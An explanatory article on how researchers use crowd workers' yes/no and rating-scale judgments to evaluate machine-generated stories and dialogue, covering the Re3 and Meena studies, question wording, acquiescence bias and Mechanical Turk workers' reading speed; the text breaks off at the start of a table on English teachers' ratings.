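# Crowdsourced yes/no evaluation of machine-generated text

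## How a yes/no crowd evaluation works

In a yes/no crowd evaluation, researchers hire people through an online platform to judge text written by a computer program. The workers read generated stories or paragraphs and answer short yes/no questions, such as whether the text is grammatical, whether it stays consistent, and whether a person wrote it. The researchers then publish the percentage of yes answers, usually beside a rival program's percentage. The method comes from research on natural language generation, the part of computer science that deals with producing text. Researchers use it mostly for open-ended writing such as stories, which has no answer key.

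### The Re3 study

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, tried to get a language model to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words with coherent plots. Their program, also called Re3, runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It drafts a plan (setting, characters, a three-point outline), writes the story passage by passage using the plan, picks the best of several candidate continuations, and then tries to correct factual errors. The main comparison program, Rolling, used the same GPT-3 without these steps. It continued the story 256 tokens (word fragments) at a time based on only the preceding 768 tokens, so after a few hundred words its input no longer included the premise. The researchers had GPT-3 generate 100 premises, and each program wrote a story for every one.

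A *system* is a program being evaluated, and an *item* is one text that it produces. The comparison of Re3 with Rolling involves two systems and 200 items.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the stories. Anyone who answers questions about an item is a *rater*, and a crowd worker is a rater hired through a platform like this one. Each task paid $1.50 and showed a worker the premise and two stories, one from each system, in random order, followed by seven questions. The instructions told workers to "quickly read or skim" the stories and estimated that the task would take about five minutes, which works out to $18 an hour. But two such stories total 4,000 to 5,000 words, so a worker who read them properly at 250 words a minute would need 16 to 20 minutes and would earn about $5 an hour. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they expected workers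 to miss details, but skimming let them evaluate more stories.

Three workers judged each pair, which gave 300 answers per question and cost $450 per comparison before platform fees. Having several raters answer the same question about the same item is called *redundancy*. No worker took part in more than one comparison.

A *property question* is a yes/no question about one named quality of an item. Only part of the Re3 form used property questions. One was "Do you think Story A was written by a human?" The five tick-boxes for writing problems (jarring changes of style, factual oddities, confusing passages, bad grammar, repetition) were in effect property questions too. For interest, coherence and relevance to the premise, workers instead chose among four options: story A, story B, both about equally good, or neither good. The researchers then converted these choices into percentages of stories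 that workers found interesting, coherent or relevant, as if each worker had said yes or no to each story.

The percentage of yes answers that a system's items receive on one question is its *approval score*. These were the scores in the comparison with Rolling, together with the number of answers, out of 300, that each one implies:

| Question | Re3 | Rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 54.3% (163) | 45.0% (135) |
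| Coherent plot | 60.0% (180) | 45.7% (137) |
| Relevant to premise | 64.0% (192) | 44.0% (132) |
| Written by a human | 83.3% (250) | 74.0% (222) |

The scores have decimals, so the researchers must have pooled all the answers. Taking a majority vote on each of the 100 stories would have produced whole percentages. The two coherence scores add up to more than 100%, so an answer of "both" must have counted as a yes for each story, and there must have been 17 more "both" answers than "neither" answers.

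Yang and colleagues used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between the two systems within matched pairs is larger than chance would usually produce. The gaps in coherence, relevance and humanness were significant at the usual threshold, a probability below 5%. The gap in interest was not, although it was 9.3 points, the same as for humanness. This is probably because of the form of the question. A worker who picked one story as the more interesting was also rejecting the other, which made the difference between the two scores noisy. On humanness, a worker could say yes to both stories, and most answers were yes.

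The four-option form also changes what a score means. A worker who thinks both plots are coherent but one is slightly better would naturally pick the better one, and the other would then count as incoherent. So Rolling's score of 45.7% does not mean that more than half of its stories lacked a coherent plot. *DOC* (2022), a paper on a later story-writing system, used the same kind of comparison and warns that such numbers are "meaningful only relative to the method being compared against". Re3 scored 60.0% for coherence when compared with Rolling, but 45.1% when compared with the stronger DOC system. The drop is in the expected direction, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later study ran Re3 on a different language model and showed raters passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words instead of whole stories.

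A system's score on a plain yes/no question can change considerably from one comparison to the next. Re3 was compared with two rival systems and with three versions of itself that each lacked one component, and its humanness scores were 83.3%, 80.0%, 80.0%, 67.3% and 87.0%. Its score varied by about 20 points even though the system stayed the same. It scored lowest when the other system scored only 59.7%, and highest when the other system scored 87.7%. Each comparison had its own group of workers, so some groups may have been readier to say "human", or a weak story may have made workers suspicious of the one beside it. The design cannot separate these explanations.

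The choice of platform can matter even more. In preliminary experiments for *DOC*, Mechanical Turk workers judged 70–80% of stories to be human-written, while raters from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, judged only 30% to be. The researchers dropped the question. In the Re3 comparisons, every story was machine-generated, so the 83.3% can be compared only with the 74.0% next to it, not with a rate for human-written stories.

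Workers who saw the same pair also often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.07 for coherence in the Rolling comparison and 0.06 for humanness. Re3 attributes this to skimming and the subjectivity of the questions.

### Why researchers ask people at all

Programs that score text automatically can avoid much of this trouble and cost. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many runs of one to four words in the output also occur in a reference text, which a human wrote for the same purpose. ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. Both make sense when the good answers all resemble one another. For example, two competent translations of a sentence will share many words.

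Two competent stories need not share any words. Guan and Huang (2020) call this the one-to-many issue in *UNION*. In their example, the opening line is "Jack was at the bar," and in the human reference Jack finds a phone on the floor and returns it. In one generated continuation, Jack drinks too much, passes out and wakes up to find a hundred dollars gone. This is a good story, but it scores 0.14 on BLEU. In another, he "get drunk and get drunk", starts drinking after the bartender has told him to leave, and returns while the police come on the way home. This continuation makes little sense but scores higher, at 0.20.

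The example is not unusual. Guan and Huang had seven Mechanical Turk workers label each of 400 short generated stories as reasonable or not, and used the average as the story's score. The correlation between these scores and BLEU was 0.03, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. On 200 longer stories it was 0.12. Their own metric, a model trained to distinguish human stories from deliberately damaged copies, reached 0.37 on both sets, which is much better but still modest. In the tests for *OpenMEVA* (2021), a benchmark for story metrics, even the best metric's correlation with human judgments was fairly low, and a system could score slightly higher on the metrics while readers found it significantly worse.

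Researchers still report overlap metrics. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU was still the most frequent automatic metric in work on dialogue, where the one-to-many problem is as bad as it is for stories. They suggest that researchers keep using it out of habit and because older datasets come with a single reference answer. The main competitor to human raters is now the language-model judge, which answers the evaluation questions itself. In 2025, 46% of the papers used language-model judges and 43% used human evaluation.

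### What researchers do now

Re3 is an unusually well-documented study. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long-form generated text. Yes/no and other two-way judgments were the most common format, used in 26% of papers. Pairwise comparison and Likert scales (ordered points with verbal labels, such as "poor" to "excellent") were each used in 22%, and bare numeric scales in 21%. Some papers used more than one format.

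This is a change from 2018–2020. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from those years and found that more than half used a 5-point scale, while pass/fail tasks were among the rarer designs. The size of the change is harder to judge because the older survey covered only Mechanical Turk studies, whereas Mei and colleagues also counted evaluations by students, domain experts and the papers' own authors, and only 13 of their papers were about stories. Scales may well still outnumber yes/no questions if one counts the two kinds of scale together.

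Studies are usually small. Among papers that reported the number of annotators, three was the most common (32%), followed by two (20%). These figures count people per study, which can differ from redundancy, the number of raters per item. Re3, for example, had three raters per pair, but any number of workers could share the pairs. The median number of annotated samples was 170, with a range from 10 to 23,040. Mei and colleagues found no consistent justification for any of these choices. No paper used a power analysis to calculate in advance how many items it would need to detect a difference of a given size.

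Only 9% of the papers gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval for their human judgments. In the rest, a reader cannot tell how much chance might have affected the reported percentage or average. The Re3 results table, for example, marks significant differences in bold but gives no interval for any score. About half the papers included the instructions that raters received, 29% mentioned pay, and 46% reported how far raters agreed. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details they thought a reader would want and gave credit for any information at all, yet the typical paper supplied 7.

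### From a click to a conclusion

Drawing a conclusion such as "Re3 writes more coherent stories than Rolling" from workers' yes/no answers requires several assumptions, any of which could be false. The question has to measure the quality the researchers care about and mean roughly the same thing to every worker. The workers have to read enough of the item to know the answer. When three workers disagree about an item, the researchers must decide whether to pool the answers or take a majority vote, and whether the disagreement comes from carelessness or a difference of taste.

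An approval score would have come out somewhat differently with other stories and other workers, so it needs a confidence interval. The interval must account for the fact that three opinions about one story carry less information than one opinion about each of three stories. Comparing two systems requires a test that accounts for this too, with enough items to have a fair chance of detecting a real difference. Even then, no statistical method can establish that more yes answers mean better text. Replacing the workers with a language model removes the problem of workers skimming the text and most of the cost, but the model's answers need the same statistical analysis and leave open the same question of whether approval means quality.

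## What the questions ask: grammatical, consistent, typical

"Grammatical", "consistent" and "typical" are everyday words that a researcher can easily put into a yes/no question without defining them. But each has several meanings, and the correct answer for a text can depend on which one is meant.

### Grammatical

A text is grammatical if its sentences follow the rules of its language for forming and ordering words, even if they are false or make no sense. "The soup folded its Tuesday into a nephew" is grammatical. A text is fluent if it reads smoothly and sounds like something a proficient speaker would write. "He did a photograph of the big rain" is grammatical but not fluent, because a native speaker would have written "He photographed the storm."

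Linguists also distinguish grammaticality from acceptability, which is how a sentence strikes the person reading it. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) compare acceptability to the perception of brightness or pain, because it arises spontaneously and an experimenter can learn about it only by asking people to report it. Acceptability doesn't always match grammaticality. "The letter the clerk the judge fired wrote arrived" follows the rules (the judge fired the clerk, the clerk wrote the letter, the letter arrived), but most readers reject it. "More people have been to Rome than I have" sounds fine until one tries to interpret it. Crowd workers who answer "Is this text grammatical?" are reporting their reaction, so awkward wording or a confusing plot can lead them to answer no, even if the text has no grammatical errors.

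Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) point out in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* that researchers' definitions of naturalness, grammaticality and fluency often overlap, so two studies may measure the same quality under different names, or different qualities under the same name.

Even researchers on the same project can disagree about grammar. In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) collected 2,600 paraphrases from crowd workers. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each paraphrase was grammatical and whether it kept the original meaning. Their kappa was 0.50 for meaning and 0.36 for grammar. At least 85% of the sentences were grammatical in every version of the task. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, so the two may have disagreed about fairly few sentences.

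Dialogue is an obvious source of disagreement:

> "Ain't nobody seen him since Sunday," Marlene said, and put the kettle on.

Marlene's double negative is regular in many English dialects, and the author chose it. A worker who applies the rules taught at school will call the text ungrammatical, while one who reads it as speech will call it grammatical. The researcher can prevent this disagreement by asking about errors outside dialogue, or about errors that the author probably did not intend.

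The length of the text also matters, because a yes/no question about a whole story doesn't specify how many errors justify a no. Suppose 2% of a system's sentences contain an error and a strict rater says no after finding one. A 10-sentence story then has an 82% chance of a yes (0.98^10) and a 50-sentence story has a 36% chance, even though the system's grammar is the same in both cases.

### Consistent

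A story is consistent with itself if no statement in it rules out another. It is consistent with its prompt if nothing in it conflicts with what the prompt laid down. It is consistent with the world if its facts are true and its events could happen. Fiction often has the first kind of consistency without the last:

> Oru the dragon ate only salt and slept for a hundred years at a time. When miners dug the last salt out of her cave, she woke forty years early, hungry, and followed the smell to the fish market.

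No part of the story contradicts another. Most readers would call it consistent, but a worker who had just spent an hour checking news summaries for factual errors might not.

Consistency with the prompt is easy to confuse with relevance. If the prompt is about a lighthouse keeper who has never seen the sea, a story in which the keeper grew up on a fishing boat is relevant but contradicts the prompt. A story about a baker is irrelevant but doesn't contradict the prompt.

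Coherence differs from consistency because it requires the parts of a text to connect. "Ben bought a lamp. The river froze in March. Aunt Ida dislikes trumpets." These sentences are consistent, because all three could be true together, but they do not make a coherent story. A system could avoid contradictions by never mentioning the same thing twice.

Late contradictions are the hardest to judge. Suppose a story mentions in its first paragraph that Dana is an only child, and 2,000 words later her brother drives her to the airport. Every sentence makes sense beside its neighbours, and the events come in a sensible order. A worker who skims, as the Re3 researchers told theirs to, will probably say that the story is consistent. A careful worker will notice the brother but must still decide whether one slip in 2,000 words makes the whole story inconsistent. "Does any statement in this story contradict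 an earlier one?" is a better question for catching such errors, because the worker then knows what to look for and that one contradiction is enough.

### Typical

Nothing is simply typical. It has to be typical of something, and for a story that could be human writing, a genre, or real events. Consider a bland story:

> Tom woke up. He ate breakfast and went to work. He came home, watched television and went to bed.

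Tom's day is very typical as a series of real events but much less typical as a story, because people seldom write about an uneventful day. The dragon story is an ordinary piece of fantasy, though nothing like it ever happened.

"Typical" also has a technical meaning, which *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) takes from information theory. A sequence is typical of a source if its probability is close to what sequences from that source usually have. The most probable sequence is often not typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but even that result is very unlikely, and nearly all sequences contain roughly 60 heads. The average probability per toss is 0.6 for the all-heads sequence and about 0.51 for a typical one. Tom's story resembles the 100 heads, since each sentence is about the most predictable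 continuation of the last. A worker could easily take "typical" to mean predictable and answer yes for the story.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, defined typicality by how often one would expect to see a text. They wanted to estimate the probability that a human source would produce a given sentence, and had about 20 Mechanical Turk workers rate each one. For headlines, a worker read a news item and rated a possible title on this scale:

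| Score | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very typical | You would expect to see this all the time |
| 4 | Typical | You would often expect something like this |
| 3 | Average | Unsurprising, but less common than a typical one |
| 2 | Specific | Correct, but only in a very specific setting |
| 1 | Rare | Correct in some context, but surprising |
| 0 | Invalid | Ungrammatical, or clearly wrong on the facts |

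The instructions also told workers to consider whether the title was grammatical, on topic and factually correct.

Options 5 to 1 describe how common a text is, while option 0 means that the text is incorrect. Averaging the scores mixes the two. The average is 2.0 if 20 workers all choose "specific" (2), and also if 12 choose "invalid" (0) and 8 choose "very typical" (5). In the first case the workers agree that the headline is correct and unusual, and in the second they disagree about whether it is a valid headline.

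Something like this happened in the study. One system produced a headline about two new vaccines that ended "were effective against go-it-alone study says". It is garbled and should count as invalid, but its average rating was 2.6, against 4.3 for the headline that a person had written. Many of the workers must have chosen something other than "invalid". (Another headline averaged 5.3, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 5, so the researchers probably numbered the six options from 1 to 6 in their analysis. The point about the garbled headline holds either way.)

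The mixture is reasonable for Hashimoto and colleagues' purpose. A human source is unlikely to produce either an ungrammatical sentence or a very strange one, so both should score low. Their check on the ratings was also good. For sentences from Reddit, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred in the corpus. But only short, common sentences occur often enough for this check. Hardly any story of several paragraphs appears twice in a corpus, so nobody can check the typicality ratings of stories this way.

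A yes/no version of the typicality question makes it harder to tell bad writing from unusual writing. If "average" and above count as yes, a correct and original headline gets the same no as a garbled one. A low approval score for typicality could therefore mean that a system writes badly or that it writes unusually.

### The story questions of Purdy and colleagues

Another approach is to ask about several narrower qualities instead of using broad words. Purdy, Wang and colleagues (2018) did this for stories in *Predicting Generated Story Quality with Quantitative Measures*, and other researchers have reused their questions many times.

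The researchers started with three six-sentence plot summaries and damaged each in four separate ways. They added grammatical errors, shuffled events, replaced nouns with unsuitable ones (such as "volcano" for "store"), or simplified clauses and inserted redundant ones. Each kind of damage had a mild and a severe version, which made 27 stories including the originals. Each of 500 Mechanical Turk workers read one story, so each story had about 18 readers. The workers rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5, although the statements would also work as yes/no questions.

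Two of the statements were that the story was enjoyable and that it was of high quality. The researchers calculated how strongly the ratings for each of the other five correlated with the ratings for these two:

| Statement about the story | Correlation with quality | Correlation with enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibits correct grammar | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Events occur in a plausible order | 0.43 | 0.45 |
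| Sentences make sense given those before and after | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Avoids repetition | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Uses interesting language | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Grammar mattered more for perceived quality than for enjoyment, and whether the sentences made sense in context mattered most for both. Purdy and colleagues suggest that repetition mattered little because the stories were so short. But the correlations probably overstate how much each feature contributes, because the same worker gave all seven ratings of a story. Someone who disliked the story may have marked it down on everything.

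None of the five statements would reliably catch the contradiction about Dana's brother, because his arrival at the wheel makes sense beside the neighbouring sentences and the order of events is plausible. The statements cover local coherence well, but a contradiction between distant parts of a long story needs its own question.

Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021) used the statements about grammar, repetition, plausible order and making sense in context in *Goal-Directed Story Generation*. They chose the last two to replace "coherence", a word that judges can interpret in different ways. They also changed the format by having 64 people, recruited through the platform Prolific, compare pairs of stories and choose the better one on each point or call them equal.

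For one of the two story endings they tested, 72% of participants preferred the main system's grammar and only 9% preferred the baseline's, even though both systems used the same version of the language model GPT-2. The main system chose among candidates GPT-2 had written, while the baseline was GPT-2 writing without guidance. The main system may have done better because it discarded candidates that were not complete sentences, and because its stories were much shorter, at about 5 sentences against 15, which left fewer places for errors. Participants may also have given the more sensible story credit for better grammar.

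Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the Reader*, changed the wording further. Their 86 participants chose which story better followed a single topic, made more sense from sentence to sentence, was more enjoyable, and used more fluent language, meaning both readability and grammar. The four answers were highly correlated. Against another system based on the same small version of GPT-2, their system won 92% of judgments on making sense, 86% on topic, and 87% each on enjoyment and fluency. Peng and colleagues concluded that coherence made the stories more enjoyable and fluent. Participants may also have formed one overall impression and given it four times. But they could tell the qualities apart when the difference was clear. Against a system that builds stories from short templated sentences, the new system won 86% of judgments on fluency and only 64% on topic.

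### Two questions in sequence: the Meena study

A system can also get a high score by being dull if the questions leave out something important. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* while evaluating Google's chatbot Meena.

Their workers read a short conversation and a reply, and first judged whether the reply made sense. The instructions were to use common sense and answer no if anything seemed off, whether confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. This question therefore covered coherence as well as consistency with the conversation and the world. For example, a chatbot that has just said it likes science fiction films fails if it then says it doesn't like films. The dragon story would also fail if a worker took "factually wrong" literally.

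If the reply made sense, the worker then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. A reply that did not make sense automatically counted as not specific. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific.

The researchers used 1,477 conversations of one to three turns, and five workers judged each reply. To test the questions, they built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They compared it with DialoGPT, a real chatbot from Microsoft:

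| | Makes sense | Specific | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

On the first question alone, GenericBot was better than DialoGPT. The second question reversed the order.

The average of the two percentages, which the researchers call SSA (sensibleness and specificity average), is equivalent to scoring each reply 0 if it makes no sense, a half if it makes sense but is generic, and 1 if it makes sense and is specific. The second question therefore reduced the reward for generic replies, but a bot that gave only generic replies could still reach 50%, almost exactly DialoGPT's score, if all of them made sense.

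People did not score 100% either. In conversations between humans, 97% of remarks made sense and about 75% were specific, for an average of 86%. Ordinary conversation includes plenty of generic remarks like "That's nice", so a chatbot that scored much higher on specificity would be unlike a person.

Adiwardana and colleagues settled on these questions after several rounds of pilot studies. Additional questions gave no more information, and more subjective questions lowered agreement between workers. Agreement was moderate even with the two they kept. Across evaluations of versions of Meena, workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time on whether it was specific. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity.

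As a further check, the researchers had workers judge whether each reply looked like something a human might say. Across chatbots, the SSA accounted for 96% of the variation in these humanlikeness scores. This is good evidence that the two questions rank chatbots in much the same order as a direct question about humanlikeness would, but weaker evidence about single replies, because each chatbot contributed only one point to the calculation.

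The same combination would help with stories. Tom's day is grammatical and consistent, and could pass as typical, so a system that wrote nothing else would get high approval scores on all three questions. (Even a question about specificity would not reveal a system that wrote the same good story every time.)

### Yes/no, rating scales and forced choice

The format of the answer also affects the result, because each format discards different information. Suppose two systems each write ten stories, and everyone agrees on what each story deserves on a scale from 1 to 5. All of system A's stories deserve a 4, while half of system B's deserve a 5 and the other half a 2.

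- On the rating scale, A wins with an average of 4.0 against 3.5.
- On a yes/no question with lenient raters, who say yes to anything from 3 up, A wins by 100% to 50%.
- If the raters are strict and say yes only to a 5, B wins by 50% to 0%.
- In a forced choice, where raters pick the better of one story from each system, the result is a draw, because B's good stories beat A's and its bad ones lose.

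Yes/no answers don't record differences between texts on the same side of the rater's threshold, and raters may have different thresholds. The wording of the question therefore matters a lot. For example, "Is this story good?" and "Is this story excellent?" could lead to opposite rankings of the same two systems.

Rating scales keep differences of degree, but one rater may use the whole scale and another only the top half. The step from 2 to 3 also may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5, although averaging treats them as equal.

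A forced choice between two texts avoids the threshold, but it does not show how good either text is. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' system clearly beat its baseline, but they described the quality of its stories as only fair, with some noticeable issues. If the form allows ties, raters may also use them to avoid difficult decisions. The researchers gave this as one explanation for the many ties in their results, including 56% of the answers on avoiding repetition in one comparison. Without a tie option, raters who saw no difference would have had to pick one story anyway, which adds noise.

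Linguists often need to know whether one kind of sentence is slightly more acceptable than another, so they have studied how well these formats detect small differences. Sprouse and Almeida (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, estimated the chance of detecting a real difference with yes/no questions, rating scales, forced choice and magnitude estimation. In magnitude estimation, people rate a sentence relative to a reference sentence. If the reference has a value of 100, a sentence that seems twice as acceptable gets 200. The estimates covered 50 differences of various sizes and groups of 5 to 100 participants.

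However, these formats differ in more than one way, since a forced choice has few options and also puts the two sentences side by side. *The effect of three basic task features on the sensitivity of acceptability* (Marty, Chemla and Sprouse, 2020) reports six more experiments that separate the effects of showing sentences together, the number of response options, and the labels on those options. Most clearly, showing related sentences together made experiments more sensitive, whatever the response scale. A continuous slider, which has unlimited options and few labels, also worked well.

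This suggests that researchers who want to detect a difference between two story-writing systems should show their stories side by side, even if they keep the yes/no questions. But the linguists' result may not fully carry over to stories. Their sentences were closely related, while two stories usually differ in plot, length and style, so raters may respond to whichever difference is most obvious. Showing stories side by side can also make a system's score depend on its competitor, as may have happened with Re3's humanness scores. Researchers who want to avoid this should probably show one story at a time, though they will need more answers.

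### Wording and the tendency to say yes

The exact wording of a question can change the answers even when everyone understands the quality in the same way. Readers can check for this only if a study reports the wording. Schoch and colleagues randomly sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020 and found that only 8 of the 51 that used human evaluation reported the wording of their questions. About half the papers in a later survey by Mei and colleagues included the instructions to raters, which suggests some improvement, although instructions are not quite the same as question wording.

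Schoch and colleagues describe several ways wording could favour one system. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" presupposes that A is more fluent. A neutral version would ask how the two compare in fluency. Instructions can also reveal what the researcher hopes to find. If a researcher's system always ends its sentences with a full stop, and the instructions say that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks, workers will know which sentences they are supposed to call formal. If the instructions include examples of good texts that resemble one system's output, workers may judge everything by its similarity to those examples.

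These cases are hypothetical, as *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* is an opinion paper and does not test the wordings on raters. The evidence it cites comes from other fields. In a 2012 experiment on computer interfaces by Dell and colleagues, people who knew which of two designs the interviewer had developed were more likely to say they preferred that design, even when it was worse. Gehlbach and Barge found, also in 2012, that people who answer similar questions placed together on a questionnaire do not adjust their answers enough from one to the next. This would help explain why answers about fluency, sense and enjoyment are so similar in story evaluations.

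Jiang and colleagues' study of paraphrases gives more direct evidence that examples influence crowd workers, although their workers were writing sentences, not judging them. The basic instructions showed two examples that changed both the words and the structure of a sentence, and 74% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning. When the examples changed only words, 90% did, but the paraphrases were less varied. Changing the bonus payments had little effect. Examples probably influence evaluation too, so a researcher who illustrates "inconsistent" with a glaring contradiction is likely to get fewer reports of subtle ones.

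Some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. A worker in a hurry has another reason to answer yes if it seems less likely than no to cause trouble with the employer. Suppose that 20% of answers are yes regardless of the text, and that careful raters would approve 80% of one system's stories and 50% of another's. The scores become 84% and 60%, so both are too high, and the difference between the systems shrinks from 30 points to 24.

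Researchers can measure this by asking the question in reverse. Suppose careful raters would find 70% of stories consistent and, as before, 20% of answers are an automatic yes. Then 76% of answers to "Is this story consistent?" will be yes, and so will 44% of a separate group's answers to "Does this story contradict itself?" The two figures add up to 120% instead of 100%, and the extra 20 points are the share of automatic answers. Tick-boxes for problems, like those on the Re3 form, do not provide the same check, because a worker in a hurry leaves them empty, which counts in the story's favour just as an automatic yes does.

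The calculation assumes that everyone else would give matching answers to the two versions. They may not, because people asked about contradictions look for them and may find some they would have missed if asked whether the story was consistent. That would also push the total above 100%, so the extra points would then be an upper estimate of automatic agreement.

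## Who the raters are and how carefully they read

Even a well-worded question gets a useful answer only if the rater has read the text. Most raters are crowd workers who never meet the researchers and who earn more per hour the faster they finish. Researchers who have checked have found that many of these workers read too fast to take in the text.

### How workers get the job

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a researcher posts a batch of tasks at a fixed price each, and workers choose tasks from a list. Unless the researcher sets a limit, one worker can do as many as they like. The researcher then accepts or rejects each piece of work. If a task is rejected, the worker isn't paid for it, and their *task acceptance rate*, the share of their past tasks that employers accepted, goes down.

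Researchers usually filter workers by acceptance rate, number of accepted tasks, and country. In Karpinska and colleagues' survey of 45 papers, those that described their filters mostly required an acceptance rate of 90–99% and between 500 and 5,000 accepted tasks. But 32 papers didn't report any filters, and 35 didn't report pay. Only 11 limited the task to English-speaking countries or tested workers' English, although all 45 evaluated English text.

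Filtering by acceptance rate excludes very few workers, because employers seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or higher. The country filter is imperfect too, since workers can hide their location with a virtual private network.

Researchers can add checks of their own. In a qualification test, workers answer questions to which the researcher knows the answers, and only those who do well go on to the real task. An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction in the middle of a form to choose a particular answer. Researchers also set a time limit for each task, but this stops only slow workers, so they have to calculate how long each worker took and discard hasty answers afterwards.

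### The same task on three days

Karpinska and colleagues tested how well the usual filters work. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Each prompt came with a story by a forum user and stories by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, which they trained further on the forum's stories. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was.

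These are rating scales, not yes/no questions, so the sizes of the differences don't carry over to approval scores. The workers' reading habits probably do, since clicking "yes" without reading is at least as easy as clicking "4". Changes in strictness also carry over, since a more lenient worker says yes to worse text.

The researchers began with the human stories and added filters one at a time. The average coherence rating was 3.92 with no filter, 4.07 when they required an acceptance rate above 90%, 3.85 when they also required 1,000 accepted tasks, and 4.11 when they also required workers to live in an English-speaking country. Only the workers' country made a clear difference. When the researchers recruited workers only from other countries, the same stories averaged 3.45.

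They then ran the task with all the filters on two more weekdays, at the same time of day and with new workers each time. Another group rated the GPT-2 stories.

| | Human stories, day 1 | Human stories, day 2 | Human stories, day 3 | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.98 | 3.94 |
| Coherence | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.05 | 3.82 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Enjoyment | 3.37 | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.42 |

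The same task gave different results on different days. Raters scored the human stories significantly higher than GPT-2's for coherence and relevance on day 1, for relevance and enjoyment on day 2, and only for coherence on day 3. A researcher who ran the task once would have seen only one of these results.

One likely reason is that a handful of workers rated more than half of the stories, while most rated only one or two. Each day's averages therefore depended heavily on who was in that handful.

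The differences were also small, given that many GPT-2 stories soon wandered away from the prompt. They became much clearer when workers rated a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. GPT-2's relevance rating dropped from 3.44 to 2.70, against 3.49 for the human stories. The human stories were also rated higher on coherence (3.83 to 3.39) and enjoyment (3.48 to 2.99). Grammar ratings were tied, as expected, because GPT-2 rarely makes grammatical mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues think that workers who see only incoherent stories start to grade them generously, and that a human story gives them a standard for comparison.

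### How long workers spend reading

Mechanical Turk reports how long each worker took, measured from accepting a task to submitting it. Some workers accept many tasks at once and do them one after another, so the reported time for one task can include time spent on others. The platform reported an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between that worker's submissions and found an average of 22 seconds and a median of 13. Someone reading 250 words a minute reads about 54 words in 13 seconds.

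The researchers counted a worker as too fast if their median time was under 40 seconds. This is a low bar, because reading 150 words at 250 words per minute takes 36 seconds. Workers who were too fast gave an average of 42% of the ratings in an experiment, with a range of 20% to 72%. Requiring an acceptance rate of 99% and 10,000 accepted tasks made little difference, as such workers still gave 35% of the ratings. When the researchers removed these workers' ratings from day 2, the coherence rating of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33.

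The platform pays per story, which encourages speed. At 20 cents a story, a worker who took 13 seconds on each would earn $55 an hour, while one who took 70 seconds, the average for the English teachers in the same study, would earn about $10.

Hasty answers shrink the difference between two systems just as automatic yes answers do. If 42% of answers come from people who have not read the text and favour neither system, a real 30-point difference in approval scores will appear as only 17 points.

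Longer texts make the problem worse. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 to suggest the next passage of a story on Storium, a website where people write stories together as a game. The site's writers rated the suggestions for their own stories. For comparison, the researchers had Mechanical Turk workers rate 100 suggestions from each of two versions of the system. The workers needed an acceptance rate of 99% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks, and they earned 50 cents per judgment, or $15 an hour if a judgment took two minutes.

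The workers also saw the part of the story that the model had received as input, since they needed it to judge whether a suggestion was relevant. The times between submissions showed that most of them did not read it. They rated relevance at 3.3 out of 5 for both versions, while the writers, who knew their own stories, gave about 2.5.

Akoury and colleagues then ran the task again, showing workers only the suggested passage and leaving out the question about relevance. Agreement between workers on fluency, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for one version and from 0.11 to 0.33 for the other. The average fluency ratings, 4.01 and 3.77, almost matched the writers' 3.96 and 3.76. So crowd workers can judge fluency well when the passage is short and they need nothing else to answer. Re3's question, about the plot of a 2,000-word story that workers were told to "quickly read or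 skim", is much more like the question about relevance.

### English teachers

Karpinska and colleagues also hired three English teachers whom they knew. The teachers rated the 200 human stories and, a week later, 200 GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second batch. Although they never saw the two kinds side by side, they clearly told them apart:

| | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
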